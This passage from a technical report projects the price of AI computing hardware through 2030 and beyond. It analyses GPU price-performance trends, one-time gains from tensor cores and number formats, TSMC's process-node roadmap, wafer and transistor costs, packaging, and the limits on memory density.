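Here *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of chips of type *i* sold in the quarter and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is their price. TPP, or total processing performance, is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Doubling a chip's speed by halving the number of bits therefore leaves its TPP unchanged.

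Average performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. A line fitted to the 12 quarters gives growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 the average rose by 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) to Blackwell (the GB200 and GB300). A line fitted in mid-2024 would have given a gain of 26 percent over four years, while a line fitted only to the later quarters would have given a factor of 16. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year instead of 49. Since the period contains only one large change of generation, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval.

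Prices are another weak point, because Epoch AI counts Google's and Amazon's chips at cost but Nvidia's at a price that includes its profit. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. If Nvidia's company-wide gross margin of about 75 percent applies to the GB300, counting that chip at cost would quadruple its performance per dollar and put it ahead of the TPU. A shift in spending toward Google's chips would also raise average performance per dollar without any technical progress.

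The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China under US export controls, accounted for a tenth of all spending in early 2025 and offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. By the end of the year it had dropped out of the data, which raised average performance per dollar.

All the speeds are peak values, and the performance users get can grow faster than peak speed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing speed. Some gains of this kind come from software. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of keynote slides, shows speedups of up to 2.5 times on A100 chips that customers already owned.

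### Why the rates differ

The measured trend depends heavily on which chips are counted. In Epoch AI's 2022 data, performance per dollar rose by 40 percent a year for the GPUs that AI researchers used, 33 percent for all GPUs, and 26 percent for the best GPU per dollar in each month. The last figure is close to the upper end of AI Impacts' 2017 range, which also followed the cheapest hardware, so the two studies agree more closely than their headline figures do. Epoch AI suspected that the 40 percent partly reflected researchers buying better GPUs as their budgets grew, and preferred the rate for all GPUs.

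Gaming cards can also distort a trend. Nvidia released the H100 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, in the same month of 2022. The RTX 4090 has a third of the H100's speed at 16 bits, but it cost $1,600, compared with about $30,000 for the H100, so it offered more than six times as many FLOP/s per dollar. It is a poor substitute in a large system because it has far less memory and no NVLink. Del Sozzo and colleagues excluded such cards for this reason and argue that Epoch AI's earlier rate of 30 percent gives too much weight to chips that few AI companies use.

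Estimates can use launch prices or actual sale prices. AI Impacts found that 32-bit performance per dollar improved tenfold every 12.5 years with launch prices and every 17 years with the prices that shops and resellers charged. Part of the difference arises because the two price series start at different dates. Resale prices also rose in 2017, when cryptocurrency miners bought GPUs in large numbers. Many data center chips have no published launch price, so Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped a third of their 102 GPUs from the price analysis.

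The price can also cover a chip, a server (as in Epoch AI's server-based method from the last chapter) or a whole machine. The price behind Pilz and colleagues' figure of 32 percent comes closest to what the budget in this projection covers, although it leaves out the building.

Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Without it, Epoch AI's 49 percent becomes 45 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues use unadjusted prices, so their 41 percent would be a few points higher in constant dollars. The right index depends on the question. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses consumer prices, which show what else the money could have bought. An index for the data industry, like the one in the server-based method, compares chips with other technology. A budget in constant dollars needs a trend adjusted with the same index.

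### Gains that happen only once

The largest differences in the table come from the number format. The three rates from AI Impacts describe largely the same GPUs over similar years, yet the fastest is almost four times the slowest. Chip designers had moved transistors from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, and AI Impacts suggested that the faster rates might reflect a "catching up" effect rather than basic technical progress. But in a later note to the forum version of Epoch AI's 2022 study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, one author wrote that 32-bit speed had been the wrong thing to track for modern AI, and that true growth was probably faster.

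Both can be right, since the faster growth was real but part of it can't happen again. In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step, to its data center GPUs. Each first-generation tensor core did 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core. Epoch AI found that chips run on average about 11 times faster with tensor cores at 16 bits than with ordinary cores at 32 bits, and about 13 times faster at 8 bits. For the H100, it gives a factor of 59 at 8 bits, but that uses the sparse speed, and the dense factor is about 30.

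Fitting a line spreads such a jump over the whole period, so it looks like steady growth. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit circuits and tensor cores together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Over the 18 years of their data, that equals growth of about 14 percent a year. Without it, their annual growth rate of 41 percent would fall to about 24 percent. This correction is rough because a jump's effect on the fitted rate depends on when in the period it occurs.

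"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, takes this furthest. One version has AI computing speed growing a thousandfold in eight years, from the P100 of 2016 to the B200 of 2024. The P100 figure is a 16-bit speed and the B200 figure a sparse 4-bit speed. With Epoch AI's chip data, the thousandfold gain splits into these factors:

| Source of the gain, P100 to B200 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Tensor cores (P100 to V100, both at 16 bits) | 6 |
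| Two dies in one package instead of one | 2 |
| Other improvements at 16 bits, 2017–2024 | 9 |
| 4-bit numbers and sparsity | 9 |

The introduction of tensor cores gave a one-time gain. A second die adds speed but also adds cost, so it does little for performance per dollar. Only the ninefold gain at 16 bits, about 37 percent a year, could be extrapolated, and chip prices also rose in those years, so performance per dollar grew more slowly than that.

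Number formats have little room left to shrink. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking and doubt that past growth rates will last, though Nvidia's 2023 slides still listed smaller number formats and more sparsity among future directions.

Even the 2026 study's adjustment for bits doesn't completely remove the effect. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100. At 16 bits the ratio is about 130, so the study apparently uses the GB300's 4-bit speed, which Nvidia raised to more than three times the 8-bit speed. Counting the GB300 at 16 bits would lower its score by about a third and reduce the growth rate of a line through the quarterly averages from 49 percent a year to about 40.

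Rubin, which came out after the data ends, continues this pattern. The chip costs about $60,000 including its memory. At 8 bits it provides 2.3 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. This is 1.7 times the average of late 2025 and at or above the trend. At 16 bits it provides 1.1 × 10¹², the same as the GB200, which Nvidia began selling two years earlier, so the trend has continued only in short formats.

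A projection should therefore settle on one number format first and apply only growth that can recur in that format. Epoch AI attributes the improvement in chips to more transistors, other manufacturing advances, and specialized design. The first two can keep delivering gains as long as factories improve, which the next chapter covers.

### The case for accelerating growth

Some forecasters think even 49 percent is too low. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that begins in 1900 with mechanical calculators. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale, which means the doubling time is shrinking. The essay's fit gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and a roughly thousandfold improvement by 2030, compared with about tenfold for an ordinary exponential.

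According to the essay, each technology, such as the transistor or the GPU, improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, until a new one replaces it. Studies that span 10 or 15 years cover only one technology and miss the jump to the next. This is a fair criticism of every study in the table above. But the essay doesn't name a successor to the GPU, and the date of the next jump is unknown, so the argument is little help in planning a budget for 2030.

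There is also recent evidence against extending the trend. A former chip designer replied that performance per dollar improved a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003, but that the next hundredfold took nine years and the one after that eleven. Others objected that transistors can't be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy. The author answered that prices can fall even if chips stop improving. That is true, but if Nvidia gave up its entire 75 percent margin, its chips would become four times cheaper, and it could make that cut only once.

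Chips released since then allow a direct test. If price-performance doubled every 0.93 years, it would grow almost 14-fold between mid-2023 and the end of 2026, and even more if the doubling time shrank. At chip prices, Rubin's 8-bit performance per dollar is 4.5 times that of the H100 at the essay's price of $30,603. The TPU v6e, at Google's cost, offers seven times as much per dollar as the H100. Even Rubin's 4-bit performance per dollar is only nine times the H100's at 8 bits. Growth has been close to the ordinary exponential, so for a thousandfold gain by 2030, performance per dollar would now have to grow more than 200-fold in four years.

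### Compounding the rate

Small differences in the annual rate of improvement lead to large differences in projected performance per dollar after a few years. The table starts from the 2026 baseline, in which $10 billion, all-in, buys 1.05 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 8 bits.

| Growth per year | Basis | Factor by 2030 | 8-bit FLOP/s for $10 billion in 2030 | Factor by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 16-bit trend without the one-time gains | 2.4 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 7 |
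| 32% | Complete supercomputers | 3.0 | 3.2 × 10²¹ | 12 |
| 36% | Chips sold, low end | 3.4 | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 16 |
| 49% | Chips sold, central estimate | 4.9 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 36 |
| 66% | Chips sold, high end | 7.6 | 8.0 × 10²¹ | 96 |

For 2030, the two ends of Epoch AI's interval differ by a factor of 2.2. By 2035 they differ by a factor of six.

The last three rows also apply a trend in chip prices to an all-in budget, which is valid only if everything else in the data center improves as fast as the chips. Of the $167,000 that a Rubin GPU costs all-in, about $60,000 is for the chip and its memory, and $107,000 is for the rest. Suppose that by 2030 chips provide 4.9 times as much speed per dollar, but the cost of the servers, network and building for a given speed falls only by a factor of 2.5. Matching the speed of one Rubin GPU would then cost 60,000 ÷ 4.9 + 107,000 ÷ 2.5 ≈ $55,000, and the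 budget would buy 3.0 times as much speed instead of 4.9 times. That matches the rate for complete supercomputers, so about 32 percent a year is a better starting point for an all-in budget than 49 percent.

### When one growth rate is enough

A top-down projection works for questions that concern only computing speed, look a few years ahead, and can accept an error of a factor of two. For example, a government may want to know when a certain amount of computing will cost a tenth of its present price. That would take about six years if performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year and about eight if it grows 32 percent, and a detailed model of every component might not narrow that range much. The method also includes improvements that nobody has announced yet, which a projection based on published product plans would miss.

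It fails when the buyer also needs memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to the memory of Nvidia's data center GPUs. Per dollar of GPU price, memory capacity grew by 9 percent a year and memory bandwidth by 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for 16-bit speed. For $10 billion in 2030, these rates give very different results from a single rate of 49 percent:

| $10 billion, all-in | 2026 baseline | 2030, everything at 49% | 2030, memory at its own rate |
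|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity (PB) | 17 | 84 | 24 |
| Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | 1,150 | 5,700 | 1,560 |

Using a single rate would overstate both by a factor of about 3.5, and the memory rates come from data that end before the 2026 price surge. The ratio of speed to bandwidth also grew 32.5 percent a year. If that continues, the 2030 successor to a chip that needs 911 operations per byte to reach full speed today will need about 2,800, while single-user decode will still perform one or two.

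None of these studies measures link bandwidth per dollar, although prices for servers and supercomputers include the network. The top-down method estimates only one of the four prices in the budget equation, the price of computing speed.

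## Projecting computing speed from process nodes

An analyst can also estimate the price of computing speed by calculating how much arithmetic a future die will do and what it will cost to make. TSMC has announced its process nodes through 2029, which is far enough ahead for a purchase in 2030. Its figures suggest that a die the size of Rubin's will then do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as today, a gain of 11 to 17 percent a year. The cost of the die hardly matters to the buyer, because the logic dies account for less than 2 percent of the cost of a Rubin GPU with its memory.

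### The cost of a die

For the cost of a working die, the calculation uses the formula from the first chapter, wafer price ÷ (dies per wafer × yield). For the speed, it uses a second formula:

speed of a die = area × transistors per mm² × operations per transistor per second

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. For a wafer with usable diameter *d* and dies of area *A*, a common approximation is

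dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² ÷ (4*A*) − π*d* ÷ √(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies along the edge. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data leaves out a 3 mm rim, which makes *d* 294 mm. A wafer then holds 62 dies of 800 mm².

Epoch AI estimates yields of 50 to 85 percent at advanced nodes, with larger dies at the lower end. If defects occur at random, the yield is e<sup>−*AD*</sup>, where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area.

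Nvidia's B200, a GPU of the Blackwell generation, has two dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer for them costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of the dies work, so one working die costs

$17,000 ÷ (62 × 0.6) ≈ $457

Two of them cost $914, close to the $900 in Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. At a yield of 40 percent, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the pair would cost about $1,370.

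Smaller dies would be cheaper. A 60 percent yield at 800 mm² corresponds to 0.064 defects per cm², and at that rate 77 percent of 400 mm² dies would work. Two working 400 mm² dies would cost $320, 30 percent less than one large die. But they would need extra links between them, and Nvidia has so far preferred large dies.

### Speed per transistor

Nvidia publishes the number of transistors in its GPUs, so the last factor in the speed formula is easy to calculate. The speeds here are dense peak values.

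| GPU | Transistors (billion) | 16-bit operations per transistor per second | 8-bit operations per transistor per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 12,400 | 24,700 |
| GB200 (2024) | 208 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 336 | 11,900 | 52,100 |

Operations per transistor have barely changed at 16 bits in three generations, so almost all of the gain in 16-bit speed since 2022 came from more transistors. A forecaster who works in 16-bit FLOP/s can therefore hold operations per transistor constant and project only the transistor count. At 8 bits, operations per transistor doubled with Rubin because Nvidia gave more of the chip to short number formats.

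A chip's transistor count depends on the number of dies, their area and their density. Rubin uses TSMC's 3 nm process, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). If its two dies are as large as Blackwell's, they have about 210 million transistors per mm². The H100 has 98 million per mm² on a single die of 814 mm². Density has thus grown about 21 percent a year since 2022, and the rest of the growth in transistor count came from using two dies instead of one.

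### TSMC's nodes through 2029

TSMC describes each new node by comparing it with an earlier one. A designer can use the improvement to run circuits faster at the same power or to save power at the same speed, but can't have both gains in full. Most of the figures in the table come from *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and those for N2 and N2P come from an earlier Tom's Hardware compilation.

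| Node | Volume production | Compared with | Density | Speed at same power | Power at same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E (3 nm) | 1.15× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| N2P | Second half of 2026 | N3E (3 nm) | 1.15× | +18% | −36% |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.20× | +10–15% | −25–30% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06× (logic only) | not given | not given |
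| A12 | 2029 | A16 | not given | not given | not given |

TSMC intends A16 and A12 for AI chips and other data center processors. Both have backside power delivery, which puts the power supply wires on the back of the wafer and leaves more room for signal wires on the front. The company plans a new node of this kind every two years. It says A16 will be ready in 2026 but doesn't expect volume production until 2027. It has published no figures for A12, but Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2.

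TSMC's rivals are unlikely to offer much higher density before 2030. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*, the analysis firm TechInsights puts N2 at 313 million transistors per mm² and Intel's 18A at 238 million. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* reports that Intel plans for its next node, 14A, to be 1.3 times as dense as 18A. 14A would then have 309 million transistors per mm² in about 2028, roughly what N2 had three years earlier.

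Wafer prices are much less certain than schedules, since TSMC doesn't publish them. Epoch AI puts a 3 nm wafer at $17,000 to $22,000. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumored prices of $30,000 for N2 and $45,000 for A16, but describes such figures as approximate because large customers pay less. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report that would put N2 at only $22,000 to $24,000.

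The lower figures have some historical support. Before 3 nm production began, some customers of Scotten Jones, who models chip costs at TechInsights, insisted that wafers would cost $20,000 to $25,000. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, writes that TSMC's accounts later implied a volume price thousands of dollars below $20,000. He also expects N2 wafers to cost less than $30,000.

### Claimed and actual density

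Two figures are in circulation for N2's transistor density. One is 313 million per mm², and TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) gives the other, 236 million. Both refer to high-density logic cells, the small standard circuits that designers assemble into a chip, so the difference of a third must come from the method of counting.

*Logic Leadership in the PPAC era* (Jones, 2021) compares processes on their smallest cells because designs differ too much to compare directly. But a fast chip uses more of the taller cells, whose transistors can carry up to twice the current but take up more area. It also needs memory and analog circuits, which pack differently from logic. TSMC's "chip density" assumes 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits.

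For logic alone, N2 is up to 1.2 times as dense as N3E. By TechInsights' count, N3E would then have about 260 million transistors per mm², and Rubin would reach 80 percent of that. By the lower count, N3E would have 197 million, and Rubin would be denser than N3E's best cells. Multiplying a real accelerator's density by TSMC's ratio from one node to the next is safer than using any absolute figure.

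Even the ratios are only a guide. Blackwell has about a third more transistors per mm² than the H100, though the two use closely related processes, so the gain evidently came from Nvidia's design.

### A die for 2030

From 3 nm to A16, transistor density rises by a factor of 1.15 × 1.085 ≈ 1.25. If A12 raises it by another factor of 1.2, the total increase is a factor of 1.5. An 800 mm² die would then have 252 billion transistors instead of Rubin's 168 billion. If operations per transistor stay the same, its 16-bit speed would rise from 2 to 3 PFLOP/s.

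The die could also run at a higher clock rate. Multiplying TSMC's speed gains gives 1.18 × 1.09 × 1.125 ≈ 1.45, so with 1.5 times as many circuits, the die would be 2.2 times as fast as Rubin's. But those gains are for the same power per circuit, so the die would also draw 1.5 times as much power as Rubin's. At Rubin's clock rate, it would draw only about 0.57 times as much. If power draw between these two points is proportional to the clock rate raised to a fixed exponent, the die can run at a 24 percent higher clock rate than Rubin's without drawing more power. Its speed would then be 1.5 × 1.24 ≈ 1.9 times Rubin's.

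The range of 1.5 to 1.9 is in line with experience, since one Rubin die is twice as fast at 16 bits as the H100's single die of four years earlier. The lower half of the range looks more likely, because TSMC promised higher clock rates for 3 nm too, but operations per transistor stayed flat.

The table applies both formulas to two current generations and two future ones. It assumes 800 mm² dies and a 60 percent yield throughout. No price for A12 has leaked, so the table uses A16's price range for it.

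| Per 800 mm² die | Blackwell (4 nm) | Rubin (3 nm) | A16 | A12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | $17,000 | $20,000 | $30,000–45,000 | $30,000–45,000 |
| Cost of a working die | $457 | $538 | $806–1,210 | $806–1,210 |
| Transistors (billion) | 104 | 168 | 210 | 252 |
| Cost per billion transistors | $4.40 | $3.20 | $3.80–5.80 | $3.20–4.80 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.5–2.9 | 3.0–3.7 |
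| 16-bit TFLOP/s per dollar of logic | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.1–3.6 | 2.5–4.6 |

The yield assumption may be too low for a mature process. TSMC reported an average yield above 80 percent for a memory test chip on N2, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that defects are falling about as fast as they did at 3 nm. Raising the yield from 60 to 80 percent would cut the cost of each die by a quarter.

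Timing is a bigger risk. TSMC's 3 nm process entered production in 2022, but Rubin, which uses it, didn't enter production until 2026. If the next gap is as long, an accelerator bought in 2030 would use A16 or an older process, and its dies would be at most 1.5 times as fast as Rubin's. The gap seems to be closing, though. Tom's Hardware's *How the AI revolution is triggering a hardware arms race* quotes the analyst CJ Muse, who says that server chips used to trail phone chips by a generation or two but now use the newest node.

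### The dispute over cost per transistor

For most of the industry's history, new nodes made transistors cheaper. Whether they still do has been disputed since 2014, when Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued that transistor costs had stopped falling at the 28 nm node, which entered mass production around 2012. Milind Shah of Google supported him in a short course at the 2023 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM). According to Or-Bach, Shah wrote on a slide that transistor cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, from Tom's Hardware, describes Shah's chart of the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28 nm, which is flat or slightly rising.

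According to Cadence, Greg Yeric of ARM pointed out in the opening keynote of an earlier IEDM that previous charts of this kind all went back to one report by the consultancy IBS. That report was based on a model, because foundries publish so little. *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Sekar, 2016) also used an IBS table to restate the claim. Shah's chart may have better sources, but it gives only relative costs, so outsiders can't check it against wafer prices.

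Jones concluded the opposite in 2021. In his model, wafers become more expensive at every node through 3 nm, but density rises faster, so the cost of a logic transistor keeps falling. The model leaves out the costs of design and of the masks that carry the circuit pattern. Both have risen sharply, but they add little to the cost of each AI chip if millions are sold.

PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* disputed the claim in its headline by citing the prices of finished products. Nvidia's GK104, a 28 nm graphics chip from 2012, had 3.5 billion transistors, and its 2023 counterpart had 35 billion, yet graphics cards had not become nearly ten times as expensive. Retail prices are weak evidence because they include profits and the cost of other parts, but a rough calculation with wafer prices supports the same conclusion. The GK104 had about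 12 million transistors per mm², so Rubin is more than 17 times as dense. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports an analyst's estimate that leading-edge wafers became a little over three times as expensive in ten years. Even if they became four times as expensive, and today's huge dies have half the yield, a transistor costs less than half of what it did at 28 nm.

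From N2 onward, the pessimists have a stronger case. N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, so with 3 nm wafers at $20,000, transistors get cheaper only if an N2 wafer costs less than $23,000. The reported 10 to 20 percent price increase would put N2 wafers near that limit. At the rumored $30,000, a transistor would cost 30 percent more than at 3 nm. Jones, who argued in 2021 that transistor costs were still falling, calls that a dramatic increase and doubts that customers would accept it. For A16, the limit is about $25,000, far below the rumored price of $45,000.

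*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node and will cost about $11 at A16. Bajarin attributes the rise partly to more expensive factories. Capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16, where manufacturers can reuse less of their old equipment. The $11 estimate seems high, because with a $45,000 wafer and the density in the table above, it implies a yield of only about 31 percent. Bajarin is more confident that the cost per transistor will rise than in the specific amounts.

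Another argument that transistor costs are rising is based on inflation. In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson calculates that 4 percent inflation adds 8.2 percent to costs over two years, so a node that is only 7 percent denser must make transistors more expensive. This is true in current dollars, but the budget equation uses constant dollars. In constant dollars, a wafer whose price rises only with inflation costs the same as before, so each transistor on the denser node is cheaper. The argument therefore depends on Hutcheson's further claim that new processes raise costs by more than inflation.

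### What a free logic die would save

The dispute matters less to someone budgeting for AI hardware than to a phone maker. Rubin's two dies cost about $1,075 together, or 12 percent of UBS's estimate for the GPU's components, close to the 13 percent that Epoch AI found for leading AI chips. If TSMC gave the dies away and Nvidia passed on only that saving, the $60,000 price of a GPU, including its memory, would fall by 2 percent. If Nvidia also gave up a 75 percent margin on the dies, the saving would be $4,300, or 2.6 percent of the all-in cost of $167,000 per GPU. A budget of $10 billion would then buy about 61,500 GPUs instead of 60,000.

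A new node helps the buyer mainly because the same package, server and building support more arithmetic. At $45,000 per wafer, two A12 dies would cost $1,345 more than Rubin's. With Nvidia's margin on top, the GPU would cost $5,400 more and the complete installation 3 percent more. It would be 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast, so 16-bit speed per all-in dollar would rise by a factor of 1.45 to 1.8, or 10 to 16 percent a year. The wafer price is the most contested number in the calculation, but at $30,000 per wafer the factor would be 1.48 to 1.83, about 2 percent higher.

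This estimate assumes that everything else stays at its 2026 price and that the faster chip has no more memory or link bandwidth than Rubin. The supercomputer trend of 32 percent a year gives a factor of 3.0 by 2030. Reaching that requires another factor of 1.7 to 2.1 from something other than denser logic.

### Gains from design, packaging and margins

Better design can get more operations out of each transistor, as Rubin did at 8 bits, but the largest past gains of this kind can happen only once. In his slides *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) says the easy gains for specialized chips in general are largely gone. By his breakdown, the TPU v2, an early Google accelerator, uses 39 percent of its silicon for arithmetic, 44 percent for memory and 2 percent for control, while a CPU core uses 21 percent for arithmetic and 30 percent for control. Control takes up so little of the TPU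 that a designer who wants more space for arithmetic has to take it from memory.

Some companies still have to catch up. In the same slides, Google's TPU v7 has five times the 16-bit speed of the TPU v5p. But Google also moved to a design with several dies, which raised its cost per chip.

Packaging offers a more certain saving. Epoch AI estimates that failed packages add about $1,000 to the cost of each B200, more than the logic dies themselves. The range is wide, from $420 to $1,700. If packaging yield rose from 80 to 97 percent, which TSMC already reaches with simpler packages, the saving would be

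($900 + $2,900) × (1 ÷ 0.80 − 1 ÷ 0.97) ≈ $830

where $2,900 is the cost of the B200's memory. This is almost as much as free logic dies would save.

Packages are also becoming larger. Their size is usually given in reticles. A reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 mm². TSMC (2026) makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 reticles for 2028, enough for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. Rubin has two compute dies and eight stacks. Adding dies barely raises speed per dollar of logic, though a larger package can save money on boards and on links between packages. The planned package would also have only two HBM stacks per compute die, compared with four for Rubin.

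Lower margins could do more than any of these. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75 to 50 percent, the price of its GPUs would halve. That would cut the all-in cost by about 18 percent and give a one-time gain of 22 percent in speed per dollar. Bajarin expected GPU margins to stay in the mid-70s into 2027 or 2028, and Nvidia's latest outlook of 71 to 72 percent is only slightly lower.

Even a margin of 50 percent and near-perfect packaging would not fully close the gap to the 32 percent trend. Cheaper servers, networks and buildings, or shorter number formats, would have to close the rest. A buyer who needs 16-bit arithmetic should therefore treat 32 percent a year as optimistic.

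### Limits on memory cells, heat and die size

SRAM, the fast memory on the logic die itself, has nearly stopped shrinking. A 7 nm SRAM cell had an area of 0.027 µm². Lapedus gives 0.021 µm² for N2, three nodes later, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. SRAM density rose by a factor of 1.5 over those nodes, from 25.0 to 38.1 million bits per mm², while the logic density gains TSMC announced compound to a factor of about 3.7.

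Nearly half of the gain in SRAM density came from reducing the share of area taken up by the circuits around the cells. Jones calculates that cells filled 67.5 percent of a memory block at 7 nm and fill 80 percent at N2. Removing the surrounding circuits would increase density by only another quarter, so further progress has to come from smaller cells.

SRAM also affects how far to trust TSMC's next density claim, for A14. N2 has 1.2 times the logic density of N3E but only 1.15 times the chip density. TSMC's standard mix is half logic, so these figures imply that the other half, memory and analog circuits, became about 1.10 times as dense. That matches the 10 percent increase TSMC reports for SRAM. For A14, TSMC claims factors of 1.23 for logic and 1.20 for the chip, which require memory and analog circuits to become about 1.17 times as dense. If those circuits stopped shrinking, A14's chip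 density would rise by only 10 percent instead of 20. Designers can avoid some of the problem by putting SRAM on a separate, cheaper die, as AMD does in some of its processors.

Heat limits the clock rate more than it limits density. By TSMC's figures, an A12 die at Rubin's clock rate would produce 43 percent less heat per mm² than Rubin, so there is room for the extra transistors. TSMC's power figures deserve some caution, though. Jones measured a chart from its N2 presentation and found an efficiency gain of 55 percent over 3 nm, while the company had announced 30 percent. The final paper left the chart out. Heat becomes a more serious problem when manufacturers stack logic dies. TSMC plans to offer such stacks on A14 in 2029, and Hennessy lists cooling among the main obstacles.

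Dies can hardly get any larger, because 800 mm² is already close to the 858 mm² that a lithography machine can expose at once. High-NA lithography, which prints finer patterns, halves that maximum. Intel plans to use it for 14A, but TSMC plans to do without it through 2029, so the large dies assumed here remain possible.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

In 2022 Epoch AI asked when transistors would become too small to shrink further. Its *Predicting GPU Performance* describes a model based on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The model predicts a GPU's speed from its number of cores and its process size, meaning the length in the node's name. In the model, both follow their past trends until they reach a limit. The model puts most of the probability for the process size limit between 0.7 and 3 nm. The limit for cores depends on how few transistors a core can have. The historical minimum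 was 600,000 transistors per core, or about 2.4 million for GPUs used in machine learning.

In the median run, process size reaches its limit around 2030 and the number of cores around 2033. Speed then stops growing, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. Epoch AI's main assumptions are that process size keeps shrinking at its past rate until it reaches the limit, that nobody stacks transistors in three dimensions, and that software can use ever more cores in parallel.

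GPU speeds have already reached the predicted range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, reaches about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32 bits. Rubin's 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits is above the range. This doesn't contradict the forecast, because Rubin's figure relies on tensor cores, which the model excludes, but it does show that a limit on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is a poor guide to the speed of AI chips.

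The model's weakest point is process size. Node names are still shrinking on schedule, and A12 will nominally be a 1.2 nm process in 2029. TSMC's figures imply that density will rise by a factor of 1.5 between the 3 nm node and A12, whereas it would rise by a factor of (3 ÷ 1.2)² ≈ 6 if the names were real lengths. Epoch AI had found that process size and the smallest dimension of a transistor moved together in its data, but the names have since shrunk much faster than the increase in density would justify. A node called 0.7 nm would therefore not mean that transistors had reached the size of an atom.

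The article's conversion to prices also needs correcting. It gives 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar at the limit, assuming a chip lasts three years. But a chip with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in that time, so the result holds only if the chip costs one dollar. At $1,000 per chip, it would be 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations per dollar.

The forecast fits the evidence better if read as a prediction of slower growth. Epoch AI quotes the 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which projected that the shrinking of basic dimensions would level off around 2028. TSMC announced a 70 percent gain in logic density for 3 nm over 5 nm, compared with 23 percent for A14 over N2 and 6 percent for A13 over A14.

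After that, density depends on new structures. Chipmakers are developing one for the 2030s called the CFET, which stacks the two types of transistor in a logic circuit instead of placing them side by side. SemiAnalysis estimates that this increases density about 1.5 times and describes integration as the key challenge. If density keeps growing at the 11 percent a year implied by TSMC's plans, it will be 2.5 times Rubin's by 2035. A12 accounts for a factor of 1.5, so the rest would require CFETs to arrive on time and ordinary shrinking to add about another 10 percent after 2030.

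## Projecting memory capacity and bandwidth

A faster logic die helps only if memory can supply it with data, and trends in memory have differed from those in logic. Ordinary DRAM cost about $3 per gigabyte in both 2016 and 2024. From mid-2025 to the end of 2026, the contract price of server DRAM rose about sixfold, and the research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to more than double in 2027. Memory capacity and bandwidth per chip are still growing, though, so a projection needs separate rates for capacity per chip, bandwidth per chip, and memory per dollar. It also has to separate the cost of making memory from the premium buyers pay while memory is scarce.

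### Why DRAM stopped shrinking

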